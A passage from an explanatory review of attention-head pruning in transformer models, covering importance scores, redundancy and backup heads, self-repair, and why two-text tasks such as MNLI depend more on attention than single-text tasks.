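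Starting from a trained model helped. In the smallest configuration, with 26 heads, Voita and colleagues' pruned model reached 28.90 BLEU, against 28.41 for a model with the same heads trained from scratch. The gates closed on encoder heads first. In the decoder, heads that attend to the translation so far survived more often in the lower layers, and heads that attend to the source sentence survived more often in the higher ones.

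### Adding attention entropy

The gradient score depends on a head's output and doesn't measure how the head distributed its attention, so a head that takes everything from one word can have the same score as a head that averages over the whole sentence. In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) noticed that some heads with low gradient scores in a BERT model for film reviews attended strongly to words that express an opinion, and that accuracy dropped sharply around the point where pruning removed those heads.

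Their score adds a term for the entropy of attention, which measures how spread out the weights are. If *a_j* is the weight on token *j* of a text with *n* tokens, then

$$\text{AE} = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \log a_j$$

This is 0 if all the weight is on one token and 1 if the weight is equal on all of them. Choi and colleagues average it over positions, stretch both the entropy and the gradient score so that the lowest head in the model has 0 and the highest has 1, and combine them:

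$$\text{HIES}_h = \alpha\,\hat I_h + (1-\alpha)(1 - \widehat{\text{AE}}_h)$$

Here the hat means that values are rescaled across the whole model, not within each layer. For example, a focused head might have a gradient score of 0.05 and an entropy of 0.1, while a diffuse head has a gradient score of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.9. With α at 0.5, the focused head's combined score is 0.475 and the diffuse head's is 0.35, so the focused head ranks higher despite its lower gradient score.

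The assumption is that focused heads tend to be specialised and hard to replace, and a separate test gives this some support. Removing half of BERT's heads, starting with the most focused, gave an average score of 66.4 on eight GLUE tasks, compared with 69.8 when heads were removed at random. Choosing which heads to remove by gradient score gave 79.5, and using the combined score gave 81.4.

Most of that last improvement came from three tasks. SST-2 gained 3.4 points, RTE 2.5 and CoLA 9.0, while QNLI was identical under both scores and QQP was slightly worse under the combined score. The CoLA figures seem to be on a scale where 50 is chance level, since some badly damaged models score exactly 50.00. If so, pruning with the combined score preserved 69% of the intact model's margin over chance on CoLA, compared with only 36% for the gradient score. Over five random seeds, the combined score's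 average advantage was two points at 50% pruning, but the methods were level at 40% and the gradient score was slightly ahead at 20%. Choi and colleagues also tuned α for each task. The combined score approaches the gradient score as α approaches 1, so tuning alone could produce a small advantage.

### The same model, different important layers

On CoLA, Choi and colleagues found that the gradient score removed heads mainly from BERT's lower layers, roughly from the bottom up, while the entropy-aware score spread its removals over lower, middle and upper layers. Averaging the 12 published head scores in three of the layers shows why:

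| CoLA | First layer | Sixth layer | Twelfth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Entropy-aware score | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The average head in the last layer has nearly four times the gradient score of the average head in the sixth layer, but about the same entropy-aware score. The model, task and heads are the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes entirely from how importance is defined.

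Choi and colleagues report similar patterns on other tasks, but their published scores are less uniform. On QQP the gradient and entropy-aware scores are almost identical for every head, which suggests an α close to 1. Three heads in the first layer have gradient scores close to zero on CoLA, MRPC and QNLI, but their entropy-aware scores are the highest in that layer on CoLA and MRPC and the lowest on QNLI. An appendix to the paper prints the formula with AE in place of 1 − AE, which would give higher scores to heads with diffuse attention, and the QNLI scores look as if they came from that version. The gradient score also does not always rise towards the top layer. On QNLI it averages 0.57 in the fourth layer and 0.44 in the last.

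Studies of larger models find the important heads in different layers again. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, Sheth and colleagues found that masking heads had the largest effects in the first three layers, the last two and a group just before the middle, and very little effect in most of the second half. In Mistral-7B, the critical heads were mostly in the first six layers. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that heads in higher layers generally matter less because the vectors at different positions become more alike there, so it makes little difference which ones a head attends to. These results conflict with the gradient scores on CoLA, but the models and tasks also differ, so the choice of measure is only one possible reason.

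Even the meaning of focused attention is open to dispute. Many heads in language models put most of their weight on the marker at the start of the text, which carries little information. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a sign of redundancy and prunes the heads that do it most. These heads have low entropy, so the entropy term in Choi and colleagues' score would favour keeping them. When Voita and colleagues measured how focused their heads were, they avoided a similar problem by leaving out attention to the end-of-sentence symbol.

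### Heads whose removal helps

Other models also have heads whose removal improves performance on some tasks, like the four encoder heads whose removal raised BLEU. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) removed heads one at a time from four language models, covering every head in four layers of each, and tested the results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, removing one head in layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%. Removing one head in the first layer, however, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

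The gains are less impressive than they look, because Nguyen and colleagues highlight the best head for each subject. They tested 12 heads in each of four layers on seven subjects, which gives 336 chances for a lucky result. Each subject also has few problems. In another layer of the same model, removing one head raised accuracy on counting and probability from 63% to 82%. The published scores are consistent with a set of about 38 problems, so this is roughly seven more correct answers. Removing the same head lowered accuracy in four of the other six subjects, including a seven-point drop in precalculus.

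Some evidence suggests that the effect isn't all luck. Nguyen and colleagues trained a system on 1,500 other problems to choose which head to remove for each question. On the test problems, removing the heads it chose led to correct answers more often than removing heads picked at random from a list of those whose removal had worked well in training. This suggests that which head is worth removing depends partly on the question.

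A negative importance means that the loss is lower, or the score higher, without the head. In this model and on these examples, the head does more harm than good on average. It may still help with other inputs, as the precalculus result suggests. Negative values also can't simply be added to predict the effect of removing several heads, because two heads that are each harmless to remove may perform the same function, and removing both may hurt.

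Pruning methods treat harmful heads in opposite ways. Sheth and colleagues keep the sign of a head's score, so heads with negative scores are among the first to be pruned. Michel and colleagues take the absolute value, so a consistently harmful head is scored as important and may be kept until near the end of pruning.

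## Redundancy within and between layers

Because heads can compensate for one another, a head is redundant only relative to the rest of the model. Michel and colleagues drew the same conclusion from ablating single heads, calling most heads "redundant given the rest of the model". Each pruning step changes the rest of the model, so a head in BERT may be redundant while the other 143 are in place but essential once half of them are removed.

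Three different situations can make a part redundant:

- Heads in one layer duplicate each other, so the remaining ones supply what the missing one did.
- A layer changes its input very little, so the next layer receives nearly the same vector with or without it.
- The trained network needs the part, but recovery training can teach the remaining parts to do without it.

Removing one of two duplicate heads can hurt a model until it is retrained. Suppose two identical heads each supply half of a signal, and the next layer needs all of it. Masking one head halves the signal and lowers the score, but further training can restore the signal by doubling the other head's output. Both heads would therefore seem important in a test without retraining, even though either one could be removed if the model were retrained.

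### Two heads, either of which is enough

The opposite case is a pair of heads that each supply the whole signal. Let *a* and *b* be 1 when the head is present and 0 when it is masked, and let the model's score be

$$v = \min(1,\,a+b)$$

The two heads together sum to 2, but the score is capped at 1. Removing either head leaves the score at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. Single-head ablation therefore gives each head an importance of zero. Gradient-based importance is also zero, because scaling one head down slightly leaves the sum well above 1 and the score unchanged.

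A third head, *c*, that does nothing would get the same scores as the two heads that perform the task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score computed one head at a time in the intact model can always distinguish a backup head from an irrelevant one.

One remedy is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It removes the heads one after another, in every possible order, and averages what each head's removal costs at the moment it goes:

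$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[\,v(\text{heads left before } h \text{ goes}) - v(\text{heads left after})\,\big]$$

Three heads can be removed in six orders. In the three orders where *b* is removed before *a*, removing *a* lowers the score from 1 to 0. In the other three, removing *a* doesn't change the score. The Shapley value of *a* is therefore 0.5, as is *b*'s, and *c*'s is 0.

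The Shapley value is less good at choosing what to prune. Suppose a fourth head, *d*, adds 0.4 to the score regardless of the others:

| Head | Loss when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0.5 |
| *b* | 0 | 0.5 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 |
| *d* | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best pair of heads to remove is *c* and either *a* or *b*, which doesn't lower performance at all. Removing the two heads with the lowest Shapley values, *c* and *d*, lowers it by 0.4. Single-head ablation gives *a*, *b* and *c* the same score of zero, and picking two of them at random removes both *a* and *b* one time in three, which lowers performance by 1. Choosing by Shapley value therefore avoids the worst pair here but doesn't find the best one, because the Shapley value averages over many combinations of heads that the pruned model will never have.

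### Layers as players in a game

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, apply the Shapley value to whole layers of language models. A 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion subsets of layers, so they estimate the values instead of testing every subset. They remove many random sets of layers and measure each pruned model's perplexity on ten samples from a collection of books. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. They then train a small neural network to predict the result from the list of removed layers, and use its predictions to average each layer's contribution over many more sets.

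One of their examples shows why layers need to be judged together. Removing layer 27 alone did the least damage, followed by layer 10 and then layer 11. But the best pair to remove was 10 and 11, with a perplexity of 15.43, against 15.45 for 27 and 10. Measuring every layer again after removing layer 27 didn't find the best pair, because that pair doesn't include layer 27. But the difference is tiny, so the example shows that layers interact, not that the interactions matter much.

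Interactions between layers seem to matter more when many layers are removed. Ding and colleagues compared their Shapley method with several others, including ShortGPT, which looks for layers whose output is close to their input. With nine layers removed from Llama-2-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 24.6 for the Shapley method and 82.0 for ShortGPT. On Llama-3-8B the figures were 45 and 2,550. Evidently, removing nine layers together can do a lot of damage even if each changes its input only slightly. With only three layers removed from Llama-2-7B, however, another method, SLEB, had slightly lower perplexity than the Shapley method.

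The same nine-layer comparison looks quite different on MMLU, where chance level is 25%:

| Llama-2-7B | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 76.0% | 41.8% |
| Nine layers removed, Shapley method | 58.4% | 27.3% |
| Nine layers removed, ShortGPT | 56.2% | 38.1% |

The model pruned with the Shapley method kept about 13% of the intact model's margin over chance on MMLU, while the one pruned with ShortGPT kept 78%. The Shapley values measured how much each layer helped to predict text from books, and some layers that helped little with this were apparently important for MMLU. A layer's redundancy therefore depends on the task as well as on the other layers.

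### Keeping one head in a layer

Michel and colleagues tested how many heads a layer of BERT needs by masking all but one. They repeated this for each of the 12 heads in every layer, leaving the other 11 layers intact. On MNLI, keeping only a layer's best head worked nearly as well as keeping all 12. The largest loss was 0.96 points, in the ninth layer, and three layers did slightly better with one head than with 12. None of the differences was significant at the 1% level.

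Picking the best of 12 heads on the test examples inflates the result. Michel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, using 5,000 training examples to choose each head they kept, and the largest loss was still 0.96 points.

The self-attention layers of the English–French translation model tolerated pruning nearly as well. Keeping only the best head in a decoder layer lowered BLEU by at most 0.04, while the largest loss in the encoder was 1.31, in the first layer. Choosing the heads on a different test set raised the largest losses to 0.66 in the decoder and 1.96 in the encoder. Attention from the translation to the source sentence tolerates pruning much less well.

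When heads in one BERT layer were masked, the 132 heads in the other layers were still working. They may have carried the same information or made the layer unnecessary, so the result doesn't show that the layer's 12 heads are near copies of each other. The experiment always kept one head in the layer, and masking all 12 would help to separate these explanations.

The losses from cutting each of the 12 layers to its best head separately add up to only 3.3 points. If the layers didn't depend on each other, a BERT with one head in every layer (92% of heads pruned) would still do well on MNLI. But accuracy fell sharply once Michel and colleagues had removed more than about 40% of the heads across the whole model. They chose those heads by gradient score instead of keeping the best one in each layer, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a layer can work with one head largely because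 other layers compensate for the missing heads.

### How redundancy develops during training

Some heads become dispensable only as training proceeds. Michel and colleagues pruned their smaller German–English model at successive points in its training. In the first two epochs, BLEU fell linearly as they removed more heads, even though they started with the supposedly least important ones. This suggests that the heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads with only the modest loss in performance already mentioned.

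Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied a mathematical model that may help explain why some heads are redundant. The model's heads must find the one informative token in a sequence of noise, and the model averages their outputs. Early in training, all the heads quickly learn the average direction of the signal. They start to differ later, as they pick up further features of the signal one after another, but some remain redundant.

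If this also happens in real models, heads could be equally important early on because they are alike. Each would supply a similar share of the signal, as in the example of the two half-signals, so masking more heads would steadily weaken the signal. This is only one possible reading, since the mathematical model has a single attention layer and a much simpler task than translation.

Redundant heads also do some harm in Sagitova and colleagues' model. Standard attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still adds noise. The model performed better with forms of attention that allow a head to be switched off.

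### Backup heads

Redundancy can also be hidden until something breaks. Self-repair means that later parts of a model compensate for an ablated part without any further training. The best-known case is GPT-2's name task, where the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, finds the right name:

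1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Four later heads use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the output of all three name movers with its average over similar sentences containing random names. This should have removed the last step, but the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now contributed to the right answer.

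Gong and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 and measured how much the backup heads compensated. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise caused the recovery, they held the backups at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined, the same pattern as in the two-head example.

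Their method for finding backups uses that pattern. It measures the effect of removing each head with the name movers in place and again without them, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. A documented backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score calculated on the intact model alone and 50% for guessing. The method requires knowing beforehand which heads to remove, in this case the name movers.

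### How much the model recovers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a much larger model from DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention sublayer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention sublayer often then contributed more to the answer than before, and late feed-forward sublayers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

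Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_h$$

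where Δlogit is the change in the right token's score and ΔDE_h is the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of what the head contributed. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied a great deal from token to token. On some tokens, the score even rose after the ablation.

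Part of the recovery is a side effect of normalisation. Before calculating its output scores, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. If the ablated head's output pointed the same way as the rest of the vector, removing it shrinks the vector, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies what is left. This can raise the right answer's score even when no later component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate the share at about 30%, but they describe this once as a share of the self-repair and once as a share of the head's direct effect. They treat the figure as only a rough indication.

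Other estimates of normalisation's role are lower. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed in the name task, the backups kept about 80% of their growth. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in a true-or-false task. Instead of removing a component, they swapped in values from the opposite answer, which needn't shrink the vector. Pruning sets a head's output to zero, which shrank the vector on every token tested in one head that Rushing and Nanda examined. Normalisation may therefore matter more in pruning than the lower estimates suggest.

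### Compensation without spare capacity

Self-repair can occur without redundancy, as the late feed-forward sublayers in Chinchilla 7B illustrate. Suppose one component adds 1 to the right answer's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. By Rushing and Nanda's definition, this is 0.7 of self-repair. But there is no backup, and removing the second component as well would not lower the score any further.

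Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is a response already present in the intact model. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they weakened the signal from one or two key neurons in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later components. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly linearly, without the jump expected if backups switched on when the signal failed. Of those 68, 52 supported the answer more as the signal weakened. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task followed the same pattern.

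*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that each layer partly cancels the output of the layer before it, and that the cancellation grows roughly in proportion to that output.

The name-task results are compatible with this account. The backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers. Removing both groups is still much worse than the separate losses suggest, so it makes little difference to pruning here whether the backups "switch on" or follow a fixed rule. The straight-line account is less secure as a general explanation, since three of the ten heads didn't fit it and the main experiments used a single task.

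### Why tasks would differ

A simple calculation shows how unequal redundancy could produce unequal losses. Suppose pruning removes each head with probability *p*, a task needs *m* different functions, and any one of *k* heads can perform each function. The chance that the task survives is

$$(1 - p^k)^m$$

| What the task needs | 30% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function, one head | 70% | 50% | 10% |
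| One function, two heads | 91% | 75% | 19% |
| One function, four heads | 99% | 94% | 34% |
| Three functions, four heads each | 98% | 82% | 4% |

Real heads don't work in this all-or-nothing way, but the calculation reproduces the flat start and later fall of many pruning curves. It also shows how curves can cross. At 50% pruning, the task with three functions does better than the task with one function and two heads, but at 90% it does much worse.

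The name task shows that backups for one step aren't enough to protect the whole task. Its name movers have the best-documented backups of any heads, yet GPT-2's accuracy on the task fell to about chance when Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the model's heads. Pruning may have removed the heads that detect the repeated name, or the name movers along with their backups.

Some functions may have no backups. Rushing and Nanda mention that two common types of head don't seem to be repaired: those that attend to the previous token, and "induction" heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict what followed it. If so, tasks that rely on these heads would be more fragile, but the observation is informal and doesn't come from a measured comparison.

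*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) comes closer to comparing redundancy between tasks. Ye trained small four-layer transformers either to reverse a list of numbers or to sort it, then looked for components that had large gradients but did little damage when removed alone. In the sorting models, removing one of these components lowered performance by 3.1 points on average, and removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the expected damage, but that compares the combined drop with the drop from a single component. The models had three or four such heads on average, so the separate drops would add up to about 11 points, and the combined drop is about four times that.

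Removing the two most extreme of these components together lowered scores by about 25 points on sorting and 10 on reversal. The larger drop on sorting is consistent with greater hidden redundancy, but the results varied so much between training runs that the difference is uncertain. Each task also had its own models, so the comparison doesn't show how one network divides its spare capacity between tasks.

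A head can also be redundant for one task and necessary for another. Wang and colleagues note that training is unlikely to preserve perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study only a small part of a model's behavior. Rushing and Nanda report that some backup name movers copy names in ordinary text, though they contribute less in the name task. Removing these backups might barely affect the name task while the name movers remain, but still hurt the model on other tasks.

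A steep pruning curve may therefore mean that the task requires many different attention functions, or that it requires only a few and the model happens to perform each with a single head.

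## Why tasks that compare two texts depend more on attention

Tasks also differ in how much they require a model to connect separate parts of a text, which only attention can do in a standard transformer. Suppose an MNLI example pairs "The shop is open" with "The shop is closed". Each sentence alone gives very little evidence of how the two are related, so the model needs to connect "open" with "closed". Classifying a film review depends less on such connections, because a word like "dull" suggests a negative review wherever it appears.

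Even SST-2 needs some attention. BERT predicts the label from the vector at a special marker at the start of the input. If pruning removed all 144 heads, this vector would be the same for every review, and so would the prediction. Performance on every task is at chance level with no heads left, so tasks can differ only in how quickly performance falls to that level as heads are removed.

A task relies on attention to the extent that it needs heads to move information between positions, regardless of which heads do it. If the reasoning above is right, tasks that compare two texts should rely on attention more than tasks with one text, and their performance should drop more when the same heads are removed.

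### Removing the most important heads

Li, Wang and colleagues tested this on a single BERT trained on five tasks at once (*Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, 2023). Each input has two texts in MNLI, QQP and QNLI, and one in AG News and SST-2. Because all five tasks share one set of weights, differences between separately fine-tuned copies can't explain the results.

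They ranked the heads for each task by the gradient score and then did the opposite of normal pruning. They removed the 30% of heads that were most important to one task, 43 of the 144, and scored the model on all five tasks without further training. As a control, they removed 30% at random. The scores are averages over three training runs:

| Heads removed | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
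|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 87.6 | 90.3 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| Random 30% | 80.7 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 93.7 | 91.2 |
| Top 30% for MNLI | 58.2 | 71.5 | 61.4 | 92.0 | 85.3 |
| Top 30% for QQP | 62.5 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 91.5 | 85.1 |
| Top 30% for QNLI | 59.3 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 91.9 | 86.4 |
| Top 30% for AG News | 65.9 | 76.3 | 69.4 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Top 30% for SST-2 | 69.5 | 77.4 | 74.0 | 86.5 | 82.5 |

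Random removal lowered performance by 2.2 to 5.2 points on the two-text tasks and by less than one point on each of the one-text tasks. This row is useful because it doesn't depend on how good the importance score is.

The losses are much larger when the important heads are removed. Even when those heads were the ones most important to SST-2, SST-2 lost 9.6 points, while MNLI lost 14.4 and QNLI lost 16.3. The model and the removed heads are the same in all three cases, so this is fairly direct evidence that the tasks rely on attention to different degrees.

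The two groups overlap a little. QQP lost only 10.2 points without SST-2's heads, while AG News lost 14.5 without its own. Correcting for chance makes the contrast clearer. Without their own top heads, AG News and SST-2 kept 79% and 77% of their margin over chance, compared with 47% for MNLI and 18% for QNLI. The QQP scores are probably F1 rather than accuracy, since they match the F1 that Li and colleagues report for BERT elsewhere. If so, always answering "yes" would score about 54, and QQP kept about 46% of its margin over that baseline.

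### Whether tasks depend on different heads

Li and colleagues were mainly interested in whether each task has heads of its own. They first express a task's score after pruning as a share of its full score. If *H_B* is the set of top heads for task B, the relative performance on task A without them is

$$RP_A(H_B) = \frac{\text{score on A without } H_B}{\text{full score on A}}$$

The dissociation score is how much worse A does without its own heads than without B's, averaged over the two tasks:

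$$D_A = RP_A(H_B) - RP_A(H_A), \qquad D = \frac{D_A + D_B}{2}$$

For example, they trained a BERT model on only AG News and QNLI. AG News fell from 94.1% to 85.9% without its own top heads and to 92.4% without QNLI's, which gives a score of 6.9%. QNLI fell from 91.1% to 53.0% without its own top heads and to 65.0% without AG News's, which gives a score of 13.3%. The average of the two scores is 10.1%.

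With more than two tasks, the first term becomes an average over all the other tasks' heads. In the five-task model, the dissociation scores were 11.1% for AG News, 9.8% for QNLI, 7.3% for MNLI, 5.3% for QQP and 3.3% for SST-2. (The paper's table swaps the first two, but the accuracies in the same table give this order.)

When both tasks in a pair have positive scores, Li and colleagues call the result a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries. They count the specialisation as distinct if the two scores average at least 10%. Every pairing of the five tasks gave two positive scores in all seven pretrained models they fine-tuned, including two GPT models. In BERT-base, four of the ten pairings reached the 10% threshold.

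A double dissociation usually has a stricter meaning, which is that removing one set of parts hurts task A more than B, and removing another set hurts B more than A. AG News and QNLI don't meet this standard. Removing the top heads for AG News lowers accuracy by eight points on AG News and 26 on QNLI, so removing either task's top heads hurts QNLI more. Of the ten pairs in the five-task table, only AG News with SST-2 and AG News with QQP meet the standard. When one task relies on attention much more than another, removing almost any important heads will hurt it more, and this can hide real differences in which heads each task uses.

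Li and colleagues tested where the specialisation comes from by freezing BERT's pretrained layers and training only the small output layers for each task. Most dissociation scores were close to zero, and only MNLI with AG News exceeded 5%. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the average by 6.3 percentage points. Training on the tasks therefore seems to create most of the specialisation, although a frozen BERT presumably does some of these tasks less well, which leaves less performance for pruning to remove.

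Even without such fine-tuning, large language models can have heads whose removal hurts one skill but not others. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reports that removing 30 heads linked to the relation between a country and its language cut Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on that relation from 98% to 49%, while accuracy on five control tasks stayed at 98%. Removing random heads didn't lower accuracy on the relation. But matching a country to its language is a much narrower skill than judging whether one sentence follows from another. The experiment also doesn't show the reverse, that removing other heads can hurt the control tasks and spare this skill.

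### Similar tasks share important heads

The five tasks in Li and colleagues' model had many important heads in common. The top 43 heads for MNLI and QNLI overlapped by 84%, those for MNLI and QQP by 81%, and those for QQP and QNLI by 78%. Every other pair of tasks overlapped by 58% to 69%, while two random sets of 43 heads would overlap by about 30%. Some heads therefore seem to matter for nearly every task, and the two-text tasks share a further group.

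The heads used for AG News and SST-2 overlapped by 64%, about as much as either task's did with those of the two-text tasks. Two single-text tasks therefore don't necessarily use the same heads, which makes sense if they are alike mainly in not needing to compare texts.

In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern using a different importance score and separately fine-tuned copies of BERT. Their score measures how much each head's links between words contribute to the right answer. Head scores correlated strongly between MNLI, RTE and MRPC, but the heads important for SST-2 differed from those important for RTE and MRPC. The three similar tasks all have two texts, so this comparison can't separate the effect of similar content from that of similar format.

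They also traced the strongest links for single examples. In one MNLI pair, the lower layers mostly gathered information within each sentence, around "supplement" in one and "extra" in the other. The model then connected the two groups of words and passed the result to the marker BERT uses to produce its answer. This fits the argument that comparing two texts depends more on attention, though one example can't show how common this route is.

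Li and colleagues found that the more similar two tasks were, the lower their dissociation score. This held for all four of their measures of similarity, one of which compared how well the fine-tuned models' sentence vectors matched brain scans of people reading. But there were only ten pairings. At least some of the measures also use the models' internal vectors, and models with similar vectors may have similar important heads almost by definition.

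### The same articles, singly and in pairs

MNLI and AG News differ in much more than the number of texts, so Li and colleagues turned AG News into a two-text task, AG-Pair, that keeps the same material. The model reads two news items and decides whether they share a topic. Each item from the original training set appears exactly twice, so word frequencies stay the same. AG-Pair has 120,000 training examples, as many as AG News, split evenly between "same" and "different".

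They trained separate BERT models on each version, together with either QNLI or SST-2, and again removed the top 30% of heads:

| Task | Trained with | Intact | Without its own top heads | Without the other task's top heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | QNLI | 94.1% | 85.9% | 92.4% |
| AG-Pair | QNLI | 94.5% | 56.2% | 64.5% |
| AG News | SST-2 | 94.3% | 89.5% | 92.3% |
| AG-Pair | SST-2 | 94.7% | 67.7% | 71.8% |

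The intact models do equally well on both versions. But when QNLI is the other task, pruning lowers performance on AG-Pair to near its chance level of 50%, a drop that the articles themselves can't explain.

Besides requiring a comparison, AG-Pair has inputs about twice as long as those of AG News. It also has two possible answers instead of four, which raises chance accuracy from 25% to 50%. Correcting for chance widens the gap between the tasks, and with QNLI as the second task, AG News kept 88% of its margin over chance while AG-Pair kept only 14%.

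AG-Pair might also be harder because the model has to recognise two topics instead of one. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a pruned model identifies each article's topic correctly with probability *q*, spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three topics, and then compares the two topics perfectly. Its accuracy on balanced pairs would be

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4q-1}{3}\right)^2$$

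With *q* at 85.9%, this gives 83%, far above the 56.2% that Li and colleagues measured. For the models trained with SST-2, the same calculation gives 87%, but the measured figure was 67.7%. Mistakes about individual topics therefore explain only part of the damage, and the rest plausibly comes from losing the ability to compare the two texts.

The estimate assumes that pruning harms topic recognition equally in both models. This may not hold, because the models have different weights and lost different heads, and the AG-Pair model may represent topics differently since it never has to name one. In a useful further control, the model would receive two articles but name only the topic of the first, which would keep the longer, two-text input and remove the need to compare.

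The dissociation scores hardly changed between the two versions. With QNLI, they were 10.1% for AG News and 10.6% for AG-Pair, and with SST-2 they were 3.5% and 4.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that task similarity affects specialisation more than input format does. Format could still have a large effect on how much a task relies on attention heads, because the dissociation score measures whether tasks need different heads, not how much they need them. Also, when performance on a task is near chance, there is little room for a difference between two sets of heads to show.

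### Earlier evidence from recurrent networks

Li and colleagues say their results agree with *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019). Most of the experiments in that paper used recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry information from word to word, with a single attention layer on top. Vashishth and colleagues replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones during both training and testing. Scores fell by about half a point on average for tasks with one text, including SST-2 and a two-topic version of AG News. They fell by 49.5% for tasks with two texts and by 51.2% for translation.

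Much of this large contrast comes from the design of the models. In the two-text models, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of vectors from the first text, and the second text can influence the answer only by changing the weights. Making the weights equal removes that influence, so accuracy on MNLI necessarily fell to chance level, from 61.1% to 34.5%. The experiment shows what happens when a model loses its only way to compare two texts, but it can't show how much attention a comparison needs.

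The losses on one-text tasks were small partly because the networks were recurrent, and their recurrent layers had already mixed information between words before attention was applied. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in a growing number of BERT's layers, performance dropped substantially on one-text tasks too. In a transformer, both kinds of task depend on attention, but to different degrees.

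### Translation

An encoder-decoder translation model has a similar bottleneck, because its decoder receives information about the source sentence only through encoder-decoder attention. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in the last of the six encoder-decoder sublayers, their English–French model's BLEU score fell by 13.56 points from 36.05. Doing the same in the fifth sublayer lowered the score by 1.55 points, and in any of the first four by at most 0.24. When they chose the heads on one test set and scored the model on another, the drop for the last sublayer was 18.89 points.

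They also pruned each kind of attention separately. Removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads was catastrophic, whereas the model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the self-attention heads left in either the encoder or the decoder. Voita and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pruned heads using learned gates. Their smallest English–Russian model started with 48 heads of each kind and kept 12 encoder-decoder heads, nine decoder self-attention heads and five encoder heads.

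These results could mean that translation needs a route from the source sentence, or that it needs many heads on that route. You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, help to separate the two. They trained translation models in which some heads had fixed attention weights, centred on a position chosen in advance whatever the words were. On eight datasets, the effects were:

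| Attention that the model can learn | Change in BLEU from the full model |
|---|---|
| All encoder-decoder attention, no self-attention | From +0.4 to −1.2 |
| None | From −4.7 to −10.3 |
| One encoder-decoder head, in the last decoder layer | From −1.1 to −3.3 |

A single learned head in the right place recovers most of what the fully fixed model loses, so a model trained with only one such head can learn to work with it. Michel and colleagues instead pruned a model that had been trained with 16 heads per sublayer, and they did not retrain it afterward. The large loss they found in the last sublayer therefore reflects how training had spread the computation across those heads.

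Fixed heads still carry information between neighbouring words, so the first row doesn't mean that translation can do without self-attention. When You et al. removed self-attention entirely from an English–Romanian model but kept the learned encoder-decoder attention, BLEU fell from 33.0 to 27.0.

### Models with another route

If pruning hurts two-text tasks because it cuts the only connection between the texts, it should hurt them less in a model that has a second connection. Hybrid language models offer a way to check this. They replace most attention sublayers with linear attention or state-space layers, which read the text in order and store it in a fixed-size summary.

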